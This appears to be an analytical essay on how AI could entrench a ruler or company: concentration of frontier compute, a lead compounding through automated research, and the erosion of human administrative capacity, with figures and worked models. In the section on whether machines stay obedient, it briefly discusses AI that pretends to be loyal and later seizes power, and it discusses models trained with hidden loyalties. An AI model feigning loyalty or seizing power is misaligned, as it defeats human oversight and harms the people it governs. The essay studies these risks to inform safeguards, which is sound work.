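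An automated army needs physical upkeep as well as software maintenance. Drones crash, batteries wear out, and damaged vehicles need new parts that come from mines and factories. Until robots can do the repairs, mining and manufacturing, a strike by mechanics or a blockade of imported chips could gradually disarm the ruler. These checks would act much more slowly than a regiment's refusal to leave its barracks. A ruler with a year's supply of spare parts could outlast most strikes, and might use the time to break the strikers' organisations.

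The ruler would also have to know that the machines still obeyed him. He could not judge the engineers' work, or that of the AI systems that replaced them. Davidson and colleagues warn that someone might stage a coup with AI that only pretended to be loyal and later took power for itself. Gunitsky makes a similar point with a story by the science fiction writer Stanisław Lem, in which a paranoid king has himself extended into every corner of his capital so that nobody is left to betray him, but then his own dreams begin to conspire against him.

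A cautious ruler might keep some human soldiers for this reason, which would preserve part of the old check on his power. But if he replaced them all and his machines overthrew him, his subjects would be no better off, because they would be no more able to resist the machines than he was.

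## Whether control of frontier compute is enough

An automated army needs chips to run its software, and many more to train it. A ruler might therefore start by trying to control nearly all frontier compute, the advanced chips and data centres needed to train and run the most capable AI systems. Chips look easier to monopolise than talent or ideas because they are expensive physical objects that few companies know how to make.

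A monopoly on frontier compute could by itself make rule irreversible only if it gave its holder much better AI than anyone else had, for long enough to be useful. The holder would then have to turn that advantage into power over people who have their own armies, courts and police. That power would also have to survive whatever opponents did in response, including refusing to supply more chips.

### Who holds the chips

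Stead and Hobbs back up their warning about unequal access to hardware with three figures. The American chip designer Nvidia accounted for 83 per cent of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of AI compute.

The figure for Amazon, Microsoft and Google is too high, because it takes five companies to reach that share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which estimates ownership from company accounts, analysts' figures and studies of data centres, puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reports that Google had the equivalent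 of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, Microsoft just under 3.5 million and Amazon 2.5 million, out of a world total of about 20 million. The three therefore owned about 55 per cent. Stead and Hobbs may have misread a notice in which Epoch AI gave "about two-thirds" as the share of all five.

The Nvidia figure measures one quarter's revenue, not a share of the chips in the world's data centres. Google's own chips, called TPUs, make up almost 4 million of the 20 million units, so Nvidia can't have supplied more than about four-fifths. Epoch AI tracks chips rather than factories, so its data can't be used to check the TSMC figure.

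| Layer | Holder | Share | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | 83% | Value of AI chips sold, first quarter of 2026 |
| Manufacture | TSMC | About 90% | Most advanced semiconductors |
| Ownership | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | 71% | AI computing power, end of 2025 |
| Ownership | Google alone | About 25% | AI computing power, end of 2025 |
| Use | OpenAI | 10–15% | AI computing power in operation, end of 2025 |
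| Country | All Chinese companies | Just over 5% | AI computing power, end of 2025 |

Control of compute is much less concentrated among AI companies than among chip manufacturers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Some developers also rent from competitors. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of one data centre and part of another from Elon Musk's xAI.

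The companies at different layers also depend on one another. Four or five customers have supplied about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, as Epoch AI notes, so Nvidia depends on the cloud companies almost as much as they depend on it. TSMC comes closest to a monopoly, but it makes chips to other companies' designs and does not build AI models.

The United States is far ahead of other countries. All Chinese companies combined own less computing power than any one of the leading American cloud companies, and their share has been falling. This estimate leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. One study that Epoch AI cites put smuggling at over 100,000 chips in 2024, far short of the millions needed to close the gap. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by the owner's nationality and gives no breakdown by location. American companies often build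 data centres in other countries, whose governments could take control of them.

Nobody could easily buy a monopoly on frontier compute. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. According to 80,000 Hours, no company earns as much as 1 per cent of world output, so buying all the new hardware would take roughly the entire income of the world's largest company.

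Compute use could still become much more concentrated. In a deliberately simple illustration from Epoch AI, two companies together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their supply every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent after five. OpenAI grew that fast in 2024 and 2025. But once the leaders have taken over most of the existing supply, they can keep quadrupling only if the whole industry does, which would require AI to speed up economic growth dramatically.

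### What more chips buy

A company with more chips can train larger models, test more ideas and run more copies of its models. It may also get better work out of the same model. James Tillman, writing in *ForeWord*, the newsletter of the research group Forethought, describes models that keep improving at a hard problem as they use more computing power, far past the most they used on any one problem in training. The first reasoning models probably gained nothing beyond that point. AI companies have begun to overcome this limit only in the past year or so, and perhaps only in certain fields, likely including mathematics and hacking because progress there is easy to recognise.

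This strengthens the case for worrying about compute. Two groups with the same model could get very different results if one used a thousand times more compute on each problem. A near-monopolist could also concentrate its chips on the few problems that mattered most, such as finding more efficient ways to train AI.

So far, though, the companies with the most chips have not always had the best models, which suggests that talent, data and good decisions matter too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million and Meta's AI laboratory 1 million. The estimates have wide ranges, especially for Google and Meta, which divide their chips between AI research and other businesses. Yet in May 2026 Epoch AI judged that DeepMind was behind both OpenAI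 and Anthropic at autonomous coding tasks, and that Meta was still spending heavily to catch up.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, seem to be even stronger evidence against the power of compute. The best of them come from China and trail the leading American models by months, although Chinese companies own only a twentieth of the world's compute.

The comparison is weaker evidence about monopoly than it seems, because American compute is divided among competitors. A twentieth of 20 million is about 1 million units, so OpenAI had less than twice as much as all Chinese companies combined. Nobody has yet seen what an AI developer could do with nine times as much compute as the rest of the world combined. Followers can also learn from products the leader sells, but a monopolist might stop selling them. An open-weight model would still limit how far behind everyone else could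 fall, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

### How a lead of months could become a vast one

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra thinks the small gap between the leading AI companies, which now makes a lasting advantage hard to imagine, could widen quickly. According to *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for a couple of years. But if AI systems greatly speed up AI research, the same few months would contain far more progress, and the gap in capability would grow even if the gap in time did not.

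Suppose one company is three months ahead of its rival when its AI systems become good enough to take over its research, and these systems make the research ten times as fast. In the three months before the rival reaches the same point, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old speed. If research became 50 times as fast, the leader would make twelve and a half years' worth of progress.

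Cotra says the outcome depends heavily on how much AI speeds up its own development. With a twofold speed-up, the leader in the example would be only six months ahead at the old pace of progress, and competitors might still be able to defend themselves against its systems. With a 50-fold speed-up, she fears that ordinary institutions and every rival AI system might be unable to defend against them, which would leave people dependent on the company's own AI for protection from it.

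But the rival is still only three months behind, so unless something stops it, it can do on 1 September whatever the leader can do on 1 June. Such a vast lead lasts only if the leader uses it in time, for example to disable competitors or persuade the government to ban them. The lead would also shrink if progress slowed for everyone, because the leader would pull ahead less while the rival caught up.

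Control of compute could supply what the three-month lead lacks. AI research takes many chips. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, and Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training runs for released models. A rival without chips for experiments may never reach the point where its own research speeds up. Similarly, a leader might have thousands of excellent AI researchers but too few chips to test their ideas quickly.

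### What a company could do to its government

Cotra describes two ways the leading company could become more powerful than its government. It could train its AI to put the company or its chief executive first, then sell it to the police and the armed forces, which would have no adequate alternative. Cotra compares the result to a government staffed by foreign double agents. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop advanced weapons, though it would face the obstacles to building and seizing hard power that Steckler describes.

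A company that tried either would start from a weak position. Its data centres are at known addresses and need a lot of electricity. OpenAI's drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Police could occupy the sites, and grid operators could disconnect them. OpenAI and Anthropic also have landlords who could lock them out, perhaps on a government's orders.

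In June 2026, a US export order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models, which were among the most capable in the world. Even American customers lost access. Gunitsky mentions the episode as a warning to foreign autocrats who rent American AI, but it also bears on company power, because it showed how easily the US government can interrupt a leading AI company's business without seizing any chips.

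The episode did not test a company that was willing to resist. Anthropic had no weapons to defy the order with, and other companies' models were nearly as good, so its customers could manage without it. A government that relied on one company's AI to defend its computer networks would hesitate to switch it off. The best time to restrain such a company is therefore before the government needs it, but the danger may look remote then.

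In a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts, 75 per cent expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state, and almost 70 per cent thought the leading AI companies would be the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035. But leverage can mean no more than getting favourable laws or large contracts, as oil companies and banks often do.

Cotra considers trying to keep several companies at the same level so that none can dominate, but that would be hard to arrange, and a closer race would leave each company less time to make its AI safe. She currently favours two other remedies.

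*Outside sale.* The law would require companies to sell access to any model they use internally. Courts, competitors and government agencies could then use AI as capable as a company's own to examine what it was doing, and the company could not build a secret advantage. The rule would work less well against a company with nearly all the compute, because outsiders would have the same model but far fewer chips to run it on. It would also force companies to sell models they had good reason to withhold, such as one that could find software vulnerabilities faster than anyone could fix them.

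*Obedience to the law.* Companies would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. They would also have to set up internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train the models otherwise. This would deal directly with hidden loyalties. It would also give a company's leaders less to gain from a monopoly, since the AI would refuse to help them break the law. The requirement could not prevent anything the law allowed.

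Both remedies need an independent body to check that companies comply, which the United States had not created by autumn 2026. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026) reports in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. A board can restrain a chief executive, but it is less likely to object to the company itself becoming too powerful.

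### When the holder is a government

A government with the same monopoly would face far fewer obstacles. It already has police and an army, and it can take over data centres by law, forbid exports and decide who may use the most capable models. Cotra's remedies would also restrain it less, because a ruler who controls the legislature can change the law that the models obey.

A reader of Cotra's who comments as Linch thinks governments are much more likely to partly or fully nationalise AI companies than a company is to overpower a government. The executive branch might then decide which models the public could use, and even what values developers trained into them. The June order supports this view. An official who can switch off a company's best models can restrain that company, but the same power would help a president who wanted sole access to them.

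Most governments do not yet control frontier compute. Gunitsky notes that even in China, private companies such as DeepSeek and Baidu build the frontier models, rather than the party or state agencies. A ruler can presumably force a private company to cooperate, but he then depends on its staff, as he would on the engineers who ran his security forces.

Recent estimates of how a tiny group might gain control of the world also treat governments as the main danger. The essay by nonplus (2026) in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, which Forethought published in November, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. This assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. If there were an even chance that both assumptions held, the risk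 from this route would be about 11 or 12 per cent.

More than half of that risk involves heads of government. According to nonplus, the most likely routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and a democracy's elected leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company come to about 8 per cent, mainly because the company would have to get past its own government, which could see the danger and has the means to stop it. An alliance with the elected leader would remove that obstacle.

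These numbers combine nonplus's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. They are more useful for comparing the routes than for settling how large the danger is. They also cover every way of taking control, so the chance that a monopoly over compute would be enough by itself must be lower. China is the obvious candidate for an autocracy that overtakes the democracies, but it has a twentieth of the world's compute, so it would have to get far more or find ways to do much more with fewer chips.

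A government that overcame all domestic opposition would still face other countries, some with nuclear weapons. Better AI would not stop their missiles unless somebody built a way to intercept them. Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, discussed one possible way, interceptors in orbit, with Davidson on Forethought's podcast. Once SpaceX's Starship rocket is in regular use, it could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity, and orbital interceptors might then threaten other countries' nuclear deterrents. Rivals could jam or hack the satellites, or strike launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but not use it.

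A ruler who wants only to be safe from his own citizens does not need to defeat foreign missiles or control most of the world's chips. Xinjiang's policing platform, one of the systems that Sania and colleagues studied, used simple rules to decide whom to detain. A monopoly on chips matters most to somebody who wants to stop any rival, at home or abroad, from acquiring equally good AI.

### How long a stockpile of chips is worth having

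Chips become obsolete quickly. Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022. By January 2026, it brought in less than a tenth of the company's AI revenue, while the newer B300 brought in most of it, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Old chips still work, but new ones do much more, so anyone who relies on a fixed stock falls behind. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing power tripled in 2025.

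Suppose that somebody holds 90 units of compute and everyone else together holds 10. The rivals then manage to cut the holder off from new chips while their own supply grows by a factor of g each year. After n years the holder's share is:

90 / (90 + 10 × gⁿ)

If the rivals' supply doubles every year (g = 2), they have 80 units after three years, which cuts the holder's share to 53 per cent, and 160 after four, which cuts it to 36 per cent. If their supply triples, as the world's did in 2025, the holder's share falls to half in two years. The last column of the table shows the opposite case, in which the holder controls the supply, doubles its own stock every year and lets nobody else have any new chips.

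| Years | Holder cut off, rivals double | Holder cut off, rivals triple | Holder doubles, rivals cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 82% | 75% | 95% |
| 2 | 69% | 50% | 97% |
| 3 | 53% | 25% | 99% |
| 4 | 36% | 10% | 99% |

Better software would delay the decline. A holder that got twice as much out of every chip would have the equivalent of 180 units, and its share against rivals whose compute doubles every year would fall to 53 per cent after four years instead of three. The real decline would be somewhat faster than the table shows, because some of the holder's chips would fail.

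The rivals would also have to cooperate. Ten countries with a combined 47 per cent of the compute may be no match for one ruler with 53 per cent, especially if he offers some of them a share of his. Cutting off his chips protects his opponents only if they survive the three years before it takes effect, and a lead of three months could be decisive.

Over a longer period, a holder's share depends much more on how much of each year's new production it gets than on what it owns at the start. If the world's stock triples every year, two-thirds of the chips at the end of each year are new. A holder who started with none but received 90 per cent of the new ones would have 60 per cent of the total after one year and 80 per cent after two. A ruler who wants a lasting monopoly therefore has to control the factories, or the companies and governments that decide where the chips go.

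No single country controls that whole supply chain. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and TSMC makes most of the advanced ones in Taiwan, for which it needs machines from the Netherlands. An American president could order Nvidia to stop selling to a rival, but the Taiwanese or Dutch government could interrupt his own supply if it opposed him. He could reduce this dependence by building factories at home, but that would take years and his opponents would see them being built.

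China's experience suggests that a partial cut-off can limit a country's compute even when the country finds a substitute. After the United States tightened its controls on Nvidia's H20 chip, official Nvidia exports to China paused and the Chinese company Huawei became the country's leading source of AI computing power, but China's share of the world's compute has still fallen. Epoch AI adds that Nvidia was preparing in April 2026 to sell China the more advanced H200, so American restrictions have loosened as well as tightened.

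A ruler with complete control of the compute supply would still need people to run the factories, power stations and data centres, just as he would need mechanics for an automated army. In Luo's terms, a monopoly over compute could raise the limit of his power by letting him develop things that nobody else could. His actual power would rise only as he used them to replace the people who could still stop him.

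Cutting off a ruler's chips may also harm the people it is meant to free. If hospitals, tax offices and the electricity grid run on his systems, they will fail along with his security forces. Opponents might then be able to bring him down but be afraid to do it.

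## Loss of the human capacity to administer and enforce

Opponents could more easily switch off a ruler's AI systems if people could still run hospitals and collect taxes without them. This fallback capacity consists of the trained people, records and procedures a state would need to keep working if it lost access to its AI systems or stopped trusting them. A government can lose this capacity unintentionally by relying on the systems and not replacing the people who leave.

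The loss matters most when power changes hands lawfully. Suppose voters remove a president whose appointees chose the AI systems that assess taxes, pay pensions and select businesses for inspection. The new president suspects the systems still favour her predecessor's friends. If enough officials can still do this work themselves, she can switch the systems off while she finds out. If not, she has to choose between using systems she distrusts and leaving pensioners unpaid. Whoever controls the systems may then hold much of the power of her office.

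### How the people and their knowledge disappear

A tax office that hands its audits to AI systems can lose its human auditors without dismissing anyone. The systems cope with a growing caseload, so the office stops recruiting. Some experienced auditors retire, and others leave because they would rather investigate companies than approve a machine's findings. The training college closes when it runs out of students.

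Much of what auditors know is unwritten, and they learn it by working beside experienced colleagues. They learn which kinds of business tend to keep a second set of books, which excuses to believe, and whom to call at customs when a shipment looks wrong. When an auditor retires without having taught anyone, her knowledge of these things is lost.

The office also redesigns its records and procedures for machines. An auditor's file used to contain letters, notes of phone calls and the reasons for each decision, but an AI system may need only a row of figures and a risk score. Ten years later, someone reading the file might not be able to tell why the office fined one company and spared another.

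Meanwhile the office's results improve. Audits take days instead of months, and each one costs less. But these figures measure the office's performance with its systems running, not whether it could manage without them for a year or would stop work within a day. The more reliable the systems are, the longer this dependence can go unnoticed, because staff rarely have to work without them.

### Ten thousand inspectors

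Suppose a country has 10,000 inspectors, 8 per cent of them leave each year, and the government hires nobody. After n years, 10,000 × 0.92ⁿ inspectors remain.

A later government decides to rebuild the service. New inspectors learn from experienced ones, so the number the service can train depends on how many it still has. If each year it can take on one recruit for every four inspectors, and 8 per cent of inspectors still leave, the staff grows by 17 per cent a year. A service with N inspectors then needs ln(10,000/N) / ln(1.17) years to return to its full strength of 10,000. The last column of the table shows the time needed to reach 6,000, which might be enough for a basic service.

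| Years without hiring | Inspectors left | Years to return to 10,000 | Years to reach 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6,591 | 2.7 | Already above it |
| 10 | 4,344 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| 15 | 2,863 | 8.0 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 1,887 | 10.6 | 7.4 |

Every two years without hiring add about one year to the rebuilding. The decline is still a ratchet, even though rebuilding is faster, because letting the service shrink takes no effort and saves money every year. To reverse the decline, a government has to find the money, the recruits and the teachers, and keep going for longer than most terms of office. A president who started rebuilding on her first day in office would have 8,140 inspectors after four years if the freeze had lasted ten years, but only 3,536 if it had lasted twenty, and her successor could then cancel the programme.

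The calculation is probably too optimistic about long freezes. After twenty years without recruitment, every remaining inspector has served at least twenty years, so many will retire just when the government needs them to train recruits. But the calculation also leaves out the thousands who quit for other work, some of whom might come back for better pay.

Modest recruitment would make a large difference. If the government hired 200 inspectors a year, a quarter of the number initially needed to replace departures, it would have 3,915 after twenty years instead of 1,887. Rebuilding would take about six years instead of eleven.

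### Whether people lose skills they stop using

So far the remaining inspectors are as skilled as ever, but they might not be if they had spent ten years approving a machine's findings. The best evidence on whether relying on AI erodes skill comes from medicine, where doctors use it to spot precancerous growths in the colon.

In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. The endoscopists found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors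 lose skills in this way.

Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the researchers told The Hospitalist that they had expected such experienced doctors to be less affected. But the study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so differences in patients or season may explain some of the drop. Tiredness may also have contributed, because the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, as Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025).

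A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

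| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first phase and the last. Experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times their odds in the first, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so the trial could have missed a modest decline. A decline as steep as the Polish one, where the odds fell to 0.69 times their earlier level, fits these results poorly, although the two studies counted different types of growths.

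The Polish study covered about six months and the Norwegian trial less than four years, and the doctors had all learned to work without AI first, so the studies don't show how people who have only ever worked with AI would perform without it. The danger to the state also doesn't depend much on forgetting. If the 4,344 inspectors remaining after ten years became a fifth worse at working without AI, the loss would be equivalent to about 870 inspectors, far fewer than the 5,656 who would have left.

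### Two capacities that governments had to rebuild

The United States once lost the ability to make part of its nuclear weapons. A plant in Tennessee produced a classified material code-named Fogbank until 1989. When the government wanted more in the 2000s to refurbish old warheads, it could not produce any. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The refurbishment fell about a year behind schedule.

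Engineers eventually rebuilt the process from surviving records, but the new material did not work properly. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original ingredients had contained an essential impurity that modern cleaning methods removed. The original workers had not known that it mattered, so even perfect records of what they knew would have left it out.

Britain's experience with trade negotiations is closer to ordinary administration. From 1973 the European Commission negotiated trade agreements on Britain's behalf, so the British civil service needed few negotiators of its own. After the 2016 vote to leave the European Union, the government had to create and staff a trade department. It hired Crawford Falconer, an experienced New Zealand negotiator, as its chief adviser. It largely copied the EU's existing agreements with many countries. It signed its first agreement negotiated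 from scratch, with Australia, in December 2021, five and a half years after the vote.

Britain could rebuild faster than the inspectors in the example because it needed hundreds of people rather than thousands and could hire them abroad. It also had time to prepare because the EU's agreements continued to apply in the meantime. A president who had to switch off a tax system would not have that time and could not easily recruit foreigners to police her own citizens.

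### What governments have announced and done

The United Arab Emirates has gone further than most governments in planning to let AI do officials' work. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of federal sectors, services and operations would run on agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, within two years. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the government will redesign its policies and procedures around what AI can do, and will judge ministers partly on how fast they adopt it. The cabinet also made digital records the official source of core data about government services.

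The UAE had carried out much less than this by late November. In May it launched four AI agents, for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat* (2026) describes them mostly as helping staff. The customer service agent, for example, looks up information for the human who answers the query. Middle East AI News reports that 50 federal bodies began 90-day projects in June to build their own agents.

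The cabinet approved a full strategy on 25 November, along with FedAI, a shared platform on which ministries can build and run agents. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) lists the strategy's targets, which include halving the time that government operations take and improving the accuracy of results by 90 per cent. None of the listed targets covers how long a ministry should be able to work without AI, and Gokulan gives no figure for how much of the work has already moved to AI.

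None of these announcements includes a hiring freeze or redundancies. The government plans to train 80,000 federal employees to use AI tools, and Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* mentions new joiners among them, so the government evidently still recruits. But an auditor who becomes excellent at supervising the tax agent may get no practice at auditing without it.

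The cabinet also approved an assistant called Mira, due in March 2027, as the "unified and exclusive" platform for federal services, according to Al-Ittihad's *مجلس الوزراء برئاسة محمد بن راشد يعتمد «ميرة» المساعد الشخصي الحكومي* (2026). If this leads ministries to close their counters and older websites, the public will lose its other ways of reaching officials, who will no longer routinely deal with people directly.

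Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates, has a separate programme for its own government. *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services* (Rashid, 2026) describes the programme's aim as making bureaucracy disappear. *Abu Dhabi’s AI-native government runs daily life* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the emirate's TAMM app already renews identity cards, books doctors and pays parking fines, sometimes before anyone asks. In November the emirate began converting its rules into machine-readable form, starting with those on food imports. AI will help check applications, but officials will make the final decision, according to *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (Free Press Journal, 2026).

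Officials who make the final decision keep their skills only if they examine the case themselves. Sania and colleagues found that users can undermine this kind of oversight. An inspector who approves 300 recommendations a day gets little practice at inspecting.

In Russia there is more talk of replacing human staff with AI than evidence of it happening. Gunitsky reports that the digital development minister told a Moscow forum in 2025 that AI could replace half or slightly more of the country's officials. Some rulers may see losing human staff as an advantage. Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its news anchors are AI-generated, need no salary and won't get arrested. They also won't interrupt a broadcast to protest against a war, as the Russian television journalist Marina Ovsyannikova did in 2022.

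The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies, so no elected successor will inherit its systems. Its plan is evidence of how fast a determined government wants to move, but not of whether a new government could change course.

### When a successor inherits the systems

A new minister normally takes over a department's computers. If its AI systems follow the instructions of whoever lawfully holds the post, she can use them from her first day. She might even be better off than with human staff, who may be loyal to another party and have fixed terms that she must wait out. When Poland's government changed in 2023, for example, the previous government's appointees stayed on and obstructed the new one.

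In that case, automation would not entrench the old government, no matter how few officials were left. The argument holds only if the successor gains control of the systems as well as the office. She needs three kinds of control, which different people may hold.

| Control over | What it lets her do | If somebody else keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials (administrator accounts and keys) | Give instructions, remove other users, read the logs | The old government's people can lock her out or go on giving instructions |
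| Models | Inspect, retrain or replace them | Hidden loyalties can survive the election, or the owner can withdraw the model |
| Maintenance | Choose who repairs and updates the systems | The contractor can delay the changes she wants or name its price |

Credentials are the easiest to hand over, because a court can order an official to surrender them and can jail one who refuses. That remedy is weaker if the official has left the country or the account belongs to a foreign company.

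The UAE wants at least 90 per cent of its agentic AI to run on secure government infrastructure, which would make it difficult for a foreign supplier to switch the systems off remotely. But Faisal (2026) reports in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* that the 17 companies that have joined FedAI include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud. A ministry can run a model on its own servers and still need the supplier's engineers to update it. The successor would then inherit her predecessor's dependence on a few specialists along with the systems.

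Sania and colleagues found that state AI systems can escape oversight whether they are centralised or fragmented. Security and military bodies often run centralised systems without formal oversight, while responsibility for fragmented systems is spread across suppliers, agencies and users. A successor who inherits a centralised system has to win control of it from one powerful agency, which may resist. If the system is fragmented, she may face no resistance but need months to find out who can change what.

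She can also keep the automation and replace the supplier, so she never needs 10,000 inspectors. This is probably the best reply to the whole argument. It works if several companies offer suitable systems and the government owns and can export its data. Rules written for machines, like those Abu Dhabi is preparing, might help, because a competitor's system could read them too. A supplier that stores everything in its own format would make the switch much slower.

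Even then, she needs some people who understand the work, though not many, to tell whether the new system is doing it properly. Suppose that a tax system wrongly spares 5 per cent of companies, and that auditors re-examine 100 companies chosen at random. The chance that they find at least one of these errors is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. But if the system wrongly spares only one company in a thousand, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. A small staff could catch widespread favouritism this way, but it would need other clues to detect favouritism towards a few of the old president's friends.

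### Retraining people with AI

AI might also shorten the rebuilding. In the inspectors example, growth is slow because beginners need experienced teachers. If AI tutors allowed the service to take one recruit for every two inspectors instead of every four, the staff would grow by 42 per cent a year. Recovery would then take 2.4 years instead of 5.3 after a ten-year freeze, and 4.8 years instead of 10.6 after a twenty-year one. The UAE is building an AI platform that gives each employee a personal training course, and a government could use the same technology to teach people to work without AI.

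The Norwegian trial is a reason for caution. The inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps while they used AI, but Pedersen and colleagues found no significant improvement in their unaided performance afterward. The tool was made to find polyps, however, and one designed for teaching might do better.

An AI tutor could explain tax law to a beginner better than most lecturers and invent thousands of practice cases, but it could teach only what somebody had recorded. That would exclude an impurity nobody had noticed and the habits of local businesses that inspectors had never written down. The successor would also need access to another company's AI, because a tutor from the distrusted supplier would be a poor choice.

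Retraining is therefore most likely to work for desk jobs with clear rules and good records, and when the old system fails or becomes suspect slowly enough to leave a year or two to prepare. It would help least if a hostile supplier withdrew the system overnight. It would also be slow for jobs such as policing, where recruits must learn to handle frightened or violent people and the government must check whether it can trust them with weapons.

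### Replacing a purged civil service

Automation could also help a successor. When a leader has filled the civil service with loyalists, the next government must either keep officials who obstruct it or dismiss them before it has replacements. If AI could do their work, the new government could dismiss the obstructive officials and still pay pensions on time.

This holds only for officials whose power comes from the work they do rather than from the law. Software could replace a Polish official who delayed a new minister's paperwork, but it could not replace a judge on the Constitutional Tribunal, because the government needed the tribunal's legal authority rather than its labour.

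The leader who carried out the original purge would benefit too. Mass dismissals have usually damaged a government's ability to govern, so even ruthless leaders had a reason to keep competent people they did not trust. AI would prevent much of that damage. A well-intentioned president who used AI to clear out her predecessor's loyalists would still leave the next president a civil service in which few people could refuse an unlawful order.

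## How earlier losses make a final seizure cheaper

If civil servants can no longer refuse unlawful orders, a president who tries to take power beyond legal limits has one fewer group to win over or frighten. She may never give such an order, and she still faces courts, voters and soldiers. But the gradual and sudden accounts of entrenchment are connected, because small losses make easier a decisive act that somebody may attempt years later.

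Hadshar expects events to follow roughly that order. She told 80,000 Hours that power grabs might often happen "at the end of some long, messy process", by which time the institutions people now want to protect may have changed beyond recognition.

### Losses that feed one another

Hadshar argues that people lose leverage once the government no longer needs their work or taxes. Her example is a cancelled election, which at present would damage the country so much that governments have good reason not to try it. In an automated economy, the factories would keep running even if people were just as angry.

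People may also find it harder to see what is happening. Events could move too fast for anyone without the best AI systems to follow, and the AI advisers that most people use might subtly favour the companies that built them. Hadshar accepts that people would resist fiercely if the danger were obvious, but she worries that even a billionaire might not be able to tell ordinary collusion between business and government from a change that will permanently end his influence. He may also be making so much money that he does not question what is happening.

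Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, summarises how these losses compound: economic disempowerment weakens resistance, confusion stops people from noticing, and power grabs become easier. Power grabs can in turn deepen these losses. According to the 80,000 Hours profile, whoever seizes a government or a leading company can use it to amass wealth and control information, so one seizure can make the next easier. Hadshar expects AI to strengthen the link between wealth and power in particular. Today, a billionaire who wants a large workforce has to find willing people with the right skills and get them to work together. With AI, he could add AI workers as fast as he could buy computing power.

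These mechanisms are plausible, but nobody has measured how strongly each loss increases the others. The evidence is thinnest on public understanding, which AI might improve by making facts easier to check. In her post *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, Hadshar says she found surprisingly little analysis of how AI would damage it. She still thinks such damage could matter more than anything else, because people who cannot make sense of events will probably lose every other contest too.

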